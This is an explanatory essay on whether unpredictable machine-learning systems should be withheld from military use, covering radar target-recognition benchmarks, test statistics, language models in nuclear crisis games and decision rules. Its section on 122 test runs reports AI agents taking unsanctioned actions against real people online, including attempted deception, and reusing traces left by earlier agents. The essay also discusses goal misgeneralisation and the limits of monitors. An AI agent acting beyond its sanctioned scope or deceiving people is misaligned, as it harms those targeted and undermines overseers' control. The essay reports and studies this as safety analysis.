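# Does uncertainty about how a learning system will behave justify withholding it from military use?

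## The argument for restraint and the terms it uses

In machine learning, developers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules. Armed forces are adding it to weapons and to the tools that help commanders choose targets. A trained system can sort through more imagery than a staff of analysts and react faster than a person. But good results in training and testing do not guarantee good results in combat. Some people conclude that armed forces should not use such systems until somebody can show how they will behave. Others answer that no weapon is fully predictable, and that a more precise weapon might spare civilians whom soldiers would have hit by mistake.

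States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), written for diplomats by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists concerns raised in those talks, including human dignity, legality, arms races, accidents and whether commanders will trust the machines. Unpredictable behaviour is one of these concerns. The argument based on it needs separate treatment because, unlike some of the others, it depends on facts that could change.

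### The argument in five premises

The argument has five numbered parts. All five go by the name of premise here, although the last is really the conclusion.

1. Nobody can predict well enough how the system will behave in new situations, meaning situations that differ from those of its training and testing in ways that matter to its output.
2. War produces such situations.
3. The harm that could follow is grave.
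4. Under uncertainty of this kind, one should not risk grave harm for the benefit on offer.
5. Armed forces should therefore withhold the system for now.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as "well enough". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate is to uphold the law of armed conflict, conceded in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that nothing is wholly predictable, including weapons under direct human control. So the premise needs a standard, and a reasonable one would be stricter for a missile than for a decoy. The premise also concerns predictability more than reliability, which UNIDIR distinguishes. A system is predictable if we know what it will do and reliable if it consistently performs well. A sensor that fails in every rainstorm is unreliable but predictable, so a commander can plan around it much more easily than around one that fails unpredictably.

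The best support for premise 2 is that an enemy has every reason to create the odd situations that a civilian driver meets by chance. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The next section, on what tests can establish, examines premises 1 and 2 together.

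The severity of the possible harm (premise 3) depends on the weapon. The ICRC observed in 2018 that few people would defend an autonomous nuclear weapon, even an extremely predictable one, but the same report records the reply that an autonomous machine gun could also kill many people. UNIDIR also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems shorten the time between decision and action until a clash escalates. The section on who may be exposed to an unpredictable system discusses this premise further, including whose harm counts and who has agreed to bear it.

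Premise 4 is the only one of the first four about what people ought to do, and a person can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion. The benefit of using the system may be large. According to the ICRC's survey of the ethical debate, the main case for autonomous weapons is that greater precision and reliability would mean less harm to civilians, though the ICRC called that claim contentious for lack of evidence. Three sections deal with premise 4, covering decision rules for cases of unknown probability, the drawbacks of withholding, and the precautionary principle. The section on drawbacks also deals with the "for now" in premise 5, since a temporary delay makes sense only if waiting has some benefit.

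The ICRC has officially backed versions of this argument. Its *Autonomous weapons* reports that on 12 May 2021 it recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. In 2026 it repeated the call for weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. "Sufficiently" has the same role here as "well enough" in premise 1. However, the ICRC proposes a treaty ban, whereas premise 5 requires only a delay. Its proposal also leaves aside software that only advises a human, which the five premises can cover.

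The argument is a conditional objection, meaning that it would no longer hold if someone showed the system to be reliable enough. An objection in principle would stand even if everyone knew the system worked perfectly. A later section gives a test for telling the two apart. Both kinds of objection reappear in the sections on the law of war and on the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, which apply the argument to existing rules and a real contract.

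### Learning systems and autonomous weapons

A learning system's behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. A good military example is a target-recognition network, which is software that labels the objects in a radar or infrared image. The ICRC could already cite such projects in 2018.

To build a neural network that classifies images, developers gather thousands of images and have people label each one as, for example, a tank, a lorry, a bus or empty ground. The network turns each image into a set of scores, one per label, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. At first the scores are useless. A training procedure compares them with the correct labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. No one writes down what a tank looks like. The network may respond to the shape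 of the hull or to the sort of ground on which tanks happened to stand in the training pictures, and the developers cannot tell which simply by inspecting the weights.

Most discussions then distinguish between freezing a system's weights after training and letting it keep learning in use. Freezing the weights keeps the system in the field the same as the one its developers tested, whereas a system that keeps learning soon differs from any version that was tested, as UNIDIR points out. But even a frozen network can receive data unlike anything in its training, and it may still give a confident answer.

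Older weapons that act without a human triggering them work differently. A landmine detonates when the load on its pressure plate exceeds a set weight. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, had been in service for more than thirty years when UNIDIR described it. People programmed its land-based equivalent, C-RAM, to recognise the signatures of particular rockets and mortar rounds, and once an operator switches it on, it fires at whatever matches.

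A mine's worst fault is that it cannot tell a soldier from a child, but anybody who knows how a pressure plate works can foresee this, so premise 1 is not the reason mines are terrible weapons. The contrast with learning systems is one of degree, though, because complex systems with fixed rules have also surprised their makers. The ICRC mentions accidents with missile and aircraft defence systems, and cites a study of the American Patriot. A defender of learning systems can fairly ask why armed forces should now apply a standard they did not apply to Patriot. The answer has to be either that learning makes surprises more likely or harder to trace, or that the older systems should have faced the same standard.

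An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. This definition is close to the ICRC's, under which such weapons "may, but need not" rely on artificial intelligence. A weapon that only navigates autonomously does not qualify. States have negotiated over a definition in Geneva, and the section on the law of war covers those talks.

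Learning and autonomy are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A landmine is autonomous but involves no learning. A target-recognition network that draws boxes around vehicles on an analyst's screen is a learning system, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as the analyst decides what to do about each box. A loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to strike, has both properties if it uses the same network and can attack without further human action.

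Premise 1 is about learning. Autonomy mostly affects what happens after a mistake, because it removes the person who might have caught it. That person is a safeguard only if she checks the system's output. The ICRC warned that a decision aid raises similar concerns when nobody compares its output with other information before authorising an attack. The argument for restraint can therefore also apply to software that doesn't fire weapons itself.

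### What withholding rules out

Withholding a system means not putting it into operational use, though research, testing or later use may still be allowed. A weapon passes through several stages before it reaches the battlefield, and whether uncertainty justifies restraint depends on the stage.

| Stage | What happens | Does withholding rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Developers build the system and test it away from combat | No |
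| Acquisition | A defence ministry buys the system, and units may train with it | No, provided that nobody uses it in operations |
| Restricted use | Forces use it in operations, under limits on target type, area, duration or number of engagements | Yes |
| Full deployment | Forces use it wherever their commanders judge it lawful and useful | Yes |

Some calls for restraint go further. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, recommended a moratorium on the development of what he called lethal autonomous robots. UNIDIR reports that he based this recommendation on the right to life and human dignity. Someone who relies on the five premises has little reason to oppose all development, since the missing evidence would come from research. But they could reasonably want that evidence before a ministry signs a large contract, because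 a ministry that has paid for a system and trained its units on it may find it hard to leave it unused.

Restricted use is the most serious alternative to withholding. Under this approach, armed forces accept that nobody can predict the system's behaviour in every situation and try to keep it out of most of them. They already do this with older autonomous weapons, which the ICRC says they mostly aim at missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Limits on time and area help because, as the ICRC also said in 2018, the longer a weapon operates and the further it roams, the more its surroundings can change between activation and attack. A ship's defences on the open sea encounter fewer unexpected situations than a drone over a town, and one at sea endangers fewer bystanders. Restriction therefore weakens premises 2 and 3 even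 if nobody solves the problem in premise 1.

Limiting how a weapon is used works only while the limits hold. UNIDIR notes that a defensive system and an offensive one can be physically identical, so a commander can convert one into the other by changing the conditions under which it may engage. The ICRC sees the limits already loosening, as militaries become interested in using these weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations. An enemy may also use a decoy or a false signal to create an unfamiliar situation, however small the area in which the weapon operates.

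### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Premise 4 depends on which kind of uncertainty it means. The usual starting point is a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He called uncertainty "risk" when it can be measured and kept the word "uncertainty" for when it cannot. People face risk when they know, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases. They face uncertainty when they don't know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group.

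A fair die is the clearest case of risk, because we can work out that the chance of a six is one in six without throwing it. A gambler who must pay £60 on a six and nothing otherwise has an expected loss of £10 a throw, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Fire insurers can't calculate from first principles how many houses will burn, but they can estimate the number by counting past fires. Knight's other example is champagne. A roughly constant share of the bottles bursts, so the producer treats the breakage as a regular cost, like labour.

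Doctors face uncertainty about a new drug before any large trial. They can list the likely outcomes, such as recovery, no effect and a few side effects familiar from related drugs, but they do not know how often each occurs. A trial can turn much of this uncertainty into risk, at least for patients like those who took part.

Some failures are of a kind that nobody anticipated. The ICRC cites the "flash crashes" of automated financial trading, which the traders overseeing the systems could not foresee and had no time to stop. Knight recognised that some events are "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement, but he did not name them. Later writers call this condition ignorance. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, uses the word for cases where people know only some of the possible outcomes and none of their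 probabilities. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* uses it only where outcomes and probabilities are both wholly unknown. The first definition suits weapons better, since engineers can always name some of the ways in which a system might fail. Below, "uncertainty" includes ignorance unless the difference matters.

The distinction matters in practice. To take invented figures, suppose a target-recognition network will take part in 1,000 engagements. If its chance of selecting a civilian vehicle is 1 in 10,000 each time, the expected number of such errors is 0.1. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected number is 10. A commander who knows which figure is right can weigh it against the errors soldiers would make in the same engagements. A commander who knows only that the chance lies between the two has no single expected loss to weigh, because the harm could be negligible or a hundred times greater.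 The ICRC made the same point when it said that assessing risk requires knowing the probability of a harm as well as its consequences, and that inherent unpredictability may make the probability impossible to know.

Knight himself wrote that when a person faces a single decision, the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct, because the person forms the best estimate possible and acts on it. If that is right, uncertainty as such gives a commander no special reason to hold back. But Knight confined the point to a decision considered in isolation, and he found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any decision that way unless a whole fortune or a life depended on it. An armed force that fields a learning system will use it many times, so its decision is not isolated. It would need to know whether the system's errors will keep to a steady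 rate, like the bursting bottles.

Past records help only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and here too the line between risk and uncertainty is a matter of degree. Knight borrowed an example from the statistics of his day, in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because the general population, unlike the army, included infants and the very old. A low error rate on a test range can mislead in the same way if the vehicles, the weather and the enemy's tricks at the front differ from those on the range.

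## Why tests do not settle how a learning system behaves in new situations

A test range is a sample of the conditions a weapon may meet, and like the army in the Philippines, that sample can be unrepresentative. Learning systems make this worse because developers build the system itself from a sample. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) call the resulting difficulty of predicting what an AI system will do in service the "predictability problem". The problem includes right answers that nobody foresaw as well as wrong ones. For example, a route planner that sends a convoy through a hospital car park may have solved exactly the problem its users gave it, but in a way nobody expected. Taddeo and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the developers had made no mistakes. If so, removing every bug would not be enough to refute premise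 1.

### How training fits a system to its sample

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss over all the labelled examples. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer.

Training minimises the average error, so rare cases have little influence on the result. If 5 of 50,000 training images show ambulances, getting all five wrong lowers a network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Cases missing from the training set have no influence, so training does not push the network towards the right answer for them.

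A network can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers set some cases aside before training and use them as a test. A good score on these unseen cases is evidence that the network will do well on future cases, provided that those come from the same source in the same proportions. But if the test images come from the same flights over the same ground as the training images, they omit the same situations, and the test can't measure how the network handles them.

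Drawing a curve through points on a graph involves a similar problem. Many curves can fit a record of ice-cream sales on days between 10 and 25 degrees. At 35 degrees, some of these curves keep rising and others fall, as sales would if people stayed indoors, and the records cannot show which is right. A network is a curve of this kind with thousands of inputs instead of one, so nobody can plot it and look for odd bends.

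### Radar recognition under changed conditions

Distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in testing and the mix in use, is the easiest of these problems to measure. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology measured it for radar images of vehicles. They collected 194,324 images by flying a synthetic aperture radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. This type of radar combines echoes from along the flight path into a picture and works in darkness and bad weather.

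The team first split the images at random into a training set and a test set, so that conditions in the two sets matched. Then they ran tests in which one condition differed between the sets. The table shows the results for SARATR-X, a network from the same laboratory and the most accurate of the ten under matched conditions.

| What differed between training and test | Training images | Vehicle types identified correctly |
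|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Angle of view: 15° below the horizontal in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 24,361 | 39.9% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar: a 60° arc in training, all other directions in the test | 18,636 | 26.4% |
| Scene: bare soil and sandstone in training, city, factory and woodland in the test | 19,584 | 19.5% |

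In woodland the network was right 2.7% of the time. Guessing at random among 40 equally common types would have given 2.5%.

Smaller training sets explain some of the decline, but not most of it. The polarisation and angle-of-view tests used training sets of the same size, yet the scores were 84.6% and 39.9%. It is also not obvious in advance which changes will matter. Trees lowered the score more than a different frequency band did, though someone new to radar might well have expected the opposite.

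The 19.5% score is not an estimate of how a real weapon would perform. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and confusing two models of SUV would not matter to a gunner. Liu and colleagues also made the changes severe on purpose, whereas an armed force would presumably train its system on more than two kinds of ground. The result is still relevant to weapons because the 96.4% score gave no reason to expect a score of 19.5%.

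The older standard test, MSTAR, is much less demanding. It is a set of radar images of military vehicles that the United States collected in the 1990s, and networks now score close to 99% on it. Most of its public images show vehicles on flat grass from one of two similar angles. Liu and colleagues report that the vehicles are correlated with their backgrounds, so a network can do well partly by recognising the ground. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

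Armed forces rarely publish error rates from combat, so the public evidence on target recognition comes mostly from benchmarks like these. More public data exists on self-driving cars. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) explains that the US road-safety regulator requires companies that put these cars on public roads to report crashes. Cummings draws lessons for weapons from the ways the cars fail and recommends more partnerships for testing military AI.

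### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two networks can do equally well in a test and behave differently outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "underspecification" for this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the test do not specify a single network, just as the ice-cream records do not specify a single curve. If developers run the same training procedure twice and change only the random starting values of the weights, they can get two networks that have the same score but respond differently to unfamiliar cases.

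The radar results show a similar pattern across networks of different designs. When training and test conditions matched, ResNet18 scored 90.6% and HDANet 89.1%, so a ministry buying on that test would have chosen ResNet18. But when Liu and colleagues trained both networks on open ground and tested them in woodland, ResNet18 scored 4.2% and HDANet 27.6%. HDANet was also trained to separate the vehicle from its background, which probably helped. As with underspecification, the first test would not have shown the buyer which network would do better in new conditions, though the term does not strictly apply here because the designs differed.

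Systems that learn by trial and error can fail in another way. Developers give such a system a reward, a number that goes up when it does what they want, and the system learns whatever behaviour earns the most. Suppose they train a drone in simulation to protect a convoy, and reward it for stopping attackers. In every simulated run, the attackers are the only vehicles that drive towards the convoy. The drone could learn to stop attackers or to stop anything that approaches. Both behaviours earn full reward in training, and they differ only when a harmless vehicle, such as an ambulance, approaches the convoy.

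Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the goal a system learned in training differs from the one its developers intended. Unlike in the radar failures, the system remains competent, so the drone in the example would track and hit the ambulance efficiently. Early demonstrations came from simple video games, so it is not yet known how often the problem would arise in a weapon.

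### Enemies, updates and other machines

A low average error rate in ordinary cases does not protect a system against an enemy who looks for the exceptions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists jamming and adversarial perturbations (alterations designed to change a network's output) among the things that such systems must withstand. Suppose a network mislabels one lorry in 10,000 as empty ground because of an unusual pattern of reflections. If the enemy discovers the pattern, it can fit reflectors to every lorry to reproduce it, and the error rate for those lorries rises from 0.01% to nearly 100% although the network is unchanged.

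When a system keeps learning in the field, its earlier test results soon become outdated. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expect that learning from the battlefield may improve a weapon's performance but will make it less predictable.

Freezing the weights keeps the old tests relevant only until the next update. When developers retrain a network to stop it from mistaking buses for troop carriers, they change weights that also help it recognise lorries, and they can't easily trace the effects. Three thousand successful trials of the old version are then evidence about the new one only if the update did not change the relevant behaviour, and somebody would need to check that. Running the old tests again restores part of the evidence, but not what the force learned from using the old version in operations.

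Armed forces cannot keep their test evidence relevant by refusing to update a system, because conditions change. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, the old version's long record covers only the earlier decoys. Updating every month keeps the system suited to current conditions but leaves very little evidence about how each new version behaves.

Systems can also behave unexpectedly in combination. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites a definition of "unexpected performance" that covers this. The term means behaviour of the whole system that did not appear during validation, arising, for example, when features interact in ways nobody anticipated. Ten systems that each passed their own tests form 45 pairs, and testers may have tried only a few of them. They can test even fewer combinations with enemy systems, which they usually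 cannot obtain.

### What Rice's theorem shows

Some formal results seem to support a stronger claim, that predicting such systems is impossible in principle. Blanchard and colleagues mention in a footnote that proofs of limits on prediction go back to the 1950s, and cite the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as never giving the output "tank", rather than properties of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

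It may still be possible to determine this for a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print a zero clearly never prints "tank". The theorem covers every possible program, and a frozen image network is a much simpler case. It always finishes after a fixed number of steps and accepts a finite number of images, so in principle one could run it on all of them.

There are far too many possible images to test a system on all of them in practice. The images in ATRNet-STAR measure 128 by 128 pixels, and in the common format each pixel has one of 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible images has more than 39,000 digits. Even if engineers had the system's output for every image, they couldn't tell from the list which outputs were mistakes, because there is no formula for what counts as a civilian vehicle. They can sometimes prove narrower claims, such as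 that no change in brightness below a certain size will alter the label of a given image. Such proofs are useful, but they don't cover an ambulance that looks unlike any in the training set.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. Even if sound, the proof does not apply to a vehicle classifier, which is not smarter than humans. A commander also rarely needs to predict specific actions. A beginner at chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's next move but can be sure it will be legal. Likewise, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, a weapon's hardware and software limit what it can do. A drone with one small warhead and half an hour of fuel could attack the wrong vehicle, but it could not destroy a city in another country.

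So the formal results do not establish premise 1 for any particular weapon. Its defenders have to rely on the practical limits of testing.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has an unknown probability *p* of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want to know how large *p* could be before a clean record would be surprising, which by convention means having a probability below 5%. So they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

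After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials don't show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes 3 million. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Firing 3,000 missiles is too expensive, so most trials take place in simulators, which differ from the battlefield in further ways.

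Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose the 3,000 trials use 100 images from each of 30 flights. Images from one flight share the same weather, season and terrain. If they are so alike that each flight amounts to one trial, *n* is 30 and the bound is 10%.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble use. Now suppose that 2% of real engagements fall outside the tested conditions, and that nobody knows anything about how the system behaves in those. The most that testers can then guarantee about the 2% is that the failure rate there is no higher than 100%. The bound on the overall failure rate is the average of the two parts, weighted by their shares:

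0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

That is about twenty-one times the original figure. More trials of the same kind would barely lower it. Thirty thousand clean trials would reduce the first term from 0.098% to about 0.01%, and an infinite number would reduce it to zero, but the second term would stay at 2%. In Knight's terms, the trials have turned uncertainty into something close to risk, but only for the tested conditions.

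Counting the whole 2% as failures may be too pessimistic, since a system is unlikely to fail in every new situation. In the radar results, the error rate depended heavily on what had changed. SARATR-X mislabelled about 80% of vehicles in new scenes, and that error rate in the untested 2% would make the overall failure rate about 1.7%. With the new frequency band it mislabelled about 11%, which would make the overall rate about 0.3%. To estimate the overall rate, a tester would have to know which changes the war will bring and how often. The 2% is also an assumption, and an enemy who has found a weakness will try to make untested situations more common.

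The same arithmetic applies to people. Armies send newly trained soldiers into situations that no exercise covered, and nobody calculates an upper bound on their error rate. The usual answer is that commanders have long experience of how people go wrong when they are tired, frightened or confused, and far less experience of how networks go wrong. That answer is reasonable, but it will weaken as experience with networks grows. It also does not show that soldiers would make fewer errors in the same engagements. A network with an upper bound of 2.1% could still do better than soldiers, but nobody has measured the soldiers' error rate.

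### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also adopting language models, which generate text and can summarise intelligence or suggest courses of action. A small change in the question can present these models with a new situation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected 380,560 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

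A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed on only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

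Consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini's answers were the most consistent but also the most likely to choose actual nuclear use, though only 1.9% of them did.

Some of the disagreement among the models' answers arose because Jensen and colleagues ran them at a setting that lets chance influence each word. A user who wanted steadier answers could lower that setting, but the differences between countries and wordings would remain. The study also had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether a panel of generals would have been more consistent. The models answered isolated multiple-choice questions and could not ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested and should be evaluated separately. Updating a weapon's software raises the same problem, because the new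 version may behave differently from the one that was tested.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer interactions. Three models played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, without seeing the other's choice, each side chose an action from a ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which was scored at 1,000. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

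GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones. The median of its highest escalation scores was 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 under a deadline, which is above the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. It crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A tester who had used only open-ended games would have concluded that the model was cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all of them.

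GPT-5.2's opponents made much the same mistake when they predicted its behaviour from earlier turns. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for eighteen turns. On the nineteenth and final turn, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced, and predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which a random-accident rule in the simulation turned into all-out war.

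These results come from a small number of games. Because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story, although he thinks the deadlines are the likelier cause. The models were also playing a game that encouraged dramatic moves, and nobody has shown that they would give a real government the same advice. For a military buyer, the useful lesson is that an evaluation without deadlines omits an ordinary feature of real crises.

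*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study that simulated a 14-day crisis. The models chose among 27 options, and their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern.

### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, discovered that some of the AI agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, a cybersecurity problem to solve in a simulated network. It ran the problem 122 times with seven models and counted 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

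Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Even if those five are treated as one model and the runs as independent, the true rate could still be nearly 7%, the approximate 95% upper limit given by the 3/*n* rule.

However, the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's behaviour changed the situation for the next. Someone studying each run in isolation would have missed this interaction.

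AISI acknowledges limits on how far the result applies elsewhere. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in several runs it had misconfigured the task, which led the agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. It also does not know whether or when the agents recognised that their targets were real. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and AISI says the behaviour went beyond what it had expected.

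None of these agents was a weapon. The findings apply more directly to agents that might plan operations or run military networks than to a missile's guidance software, which cannot open an internet account. They also give an example of relying on evidence about older systems when using newer ones. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

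### Limits on use, monitoring and better tests

Engineers can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting a principle from British safety regulation, under which operators must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", though they say this would not be enough alone. They also hold that the acceptable risk should fall as the impact of the decision rises. This partly clarifies what "well enough" means in premise 1, since we need much less evidence about a system that recommends which lorry to repair first than about one that selects targets.

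The simplest measure is to limit the conditions of use. Blanchard and colleagues list geofencing, which keeps a weapon inside set boundaries, along with limits on how long it operates and a way to switch it off remotely. If restricting a system to the open sea cut the share of untested situations in the earlier calculation from 2% to 0.1%, the bound on the failure rate would fall from 2.1% to about 0.2% without any change to the network.

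A boundary on a map controls where the weapon goes, but the network responds to what the weapon's sensors pick up there. One square kilometre can contain both bare soil and woodland, and a fishing boat of an unfamiliar shape can enter the area. Someone still has to estimate how often such things will occur inside the boundary, and that estimate rests more on judgement than on trials.

Monitoring is meant to catch unfamiliar situations as they occur. Developers can add software that measures how much an input differs from the training data and blocks an attack if the difference is too great, or they can have an operator watch. If a monitor caught 90% of the untested 2%, the bound would fall to about 0.3%. But the 90% is hard to establish, because testers can only try the monitor on unfamiliar inputs that they have thought of. Its success rate on the others is as uncertain as the system's own.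 Setting the monitor to block anything slightly unusual would help, but a weapon that could not fire in common conditions such as rain would have little military value.

An operator overseeing a weapon may also have only seconds to respond to unexpected behaviour. AISI took three days to notice the behaviour in its incident, then contained it within about an hour. The alert came from general network security because AISI had no monitoring built to watch that evaluation live. It is now adding some.

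Better test design is the most promising of these measures because it can extend testing to conditions that earlier tests missed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, treats their unpredictability as inherent but accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce it. To see how much, suppose that testers in the calculation above identify the conditions that make up the missing 2% and run 300 trials in them without a failure. The bound for those conditions is then 3/300, or 1%, and the overall bound becomes 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1%, or about 0.12%. Even millions more trials in the original conditions could not lower the overall bound this far. Because both bounds have to hold at once, confidence in the total is closer to 90% than to 95%.

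Testers can choose such trials by varying details that should not affect the output, such as the background behind a vehicle or the order of the answers, and by having a team play the enemy. Separate sets of test images for each scene and viewing angle, like those of Liu and colleagues, also show where a network fails. Its developers can then collect more data for those conditions, or its users can avoid them.

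Testing works for conditions that somebody can name and reproduce, such as a desert sandstorm or a known type of decoy. It cannot cover a decoy that the enemy has not built yet, or an interaction with an allied system that is still in development. Testers would also have to repeat at least some of the trials after each major update. States have some legal duties to test new weapons, which the section on the law of war covers. But even an armed force that carries out every test it can think of will have to decide how to treat the situations it could not test.

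## What different decision rules recommend when the probabilities are unknown

Premise 4, that one should not risk grave harm under uncertainty, assumes some rule for choosing when nobody knows how likely the outcomes are. Decision theorists have developed several such rules, which can recommend different choices in the same problem, so it helps to apply each to one example.

### An invented campaign

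Suppose an army preparing for a campaign can deploy a learning system fully, restrict its use, or withhold it and keep its existing weapons. The system will either behave as it did in testing or fail in new situations. The table shows how many people would die in the campaign in each case. The figures are invented and give every death equal weight.

| Option | System behaves as tested | System fails in new situations |
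|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 20 | 200 |
| Restricted use | 35 | 70 |
| Withhold | 50 | 50 |

Deploying the system results in the fewest deaths if it works and the most if it fails. Restricting its use gives up some of the benefit but prevents most of the harm. Withholding it results in 50 deaths in both cases, because the system's reliability has no effect if it isn't used.

Here *p* is the probability that the system fails in this campaign, whereas in the previous section it was the probability of failure in a single trial.

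### Expected loss and the demand for one probability

Weighting each option's two losses by their probabilities gives its expected loss:

- Deploy: (1 − *p*) × 20 + *p* × 200 = 20 + 180*p*
- Restricted use: (1 − *p*) × 35 + *p* × 70 = 35 + 35*p*
- Withhold: (1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × 50 = 50

Deployment and restricted use have the same expected loss when 20 + 180*p* = 35 + 35*p*, which gives *p* = 15/145, or about 0.10. Restricted use and withholding have the same expected loss when 35 + 35*p* = 50, which gives *p* = 15/35, or about 0.43. An army that minimises expected loss therefore deploys the system if *p* is below about 0.10, restricts it if *p* is between 0.10 and 0.43, and withholds it if *p* is higher.

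Expected utility theory does the same calculation with a measure of how good each outcome is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. If an army faced many such choices and its probabilities were accurate, following the rule would lead to the fewest deaths in the long run. The rule also counts the benefits of a system that works, and evidence that changes *p* can change the decision.

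But the army needs a value for *p*, the probability that the system fails. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, hold that a rational person can always settle on one, however little evidence there is. They infer it from the bets she would prefer. If an officer would rather stake a prize on the system failing than on a die showing six, her *p* is above 1/6. If she would rather stake it on a coin landing heads than on the system failing, her *p* is below 1/2, and further comparisons narrow the range. The statistician L. J. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as though she had such a number.

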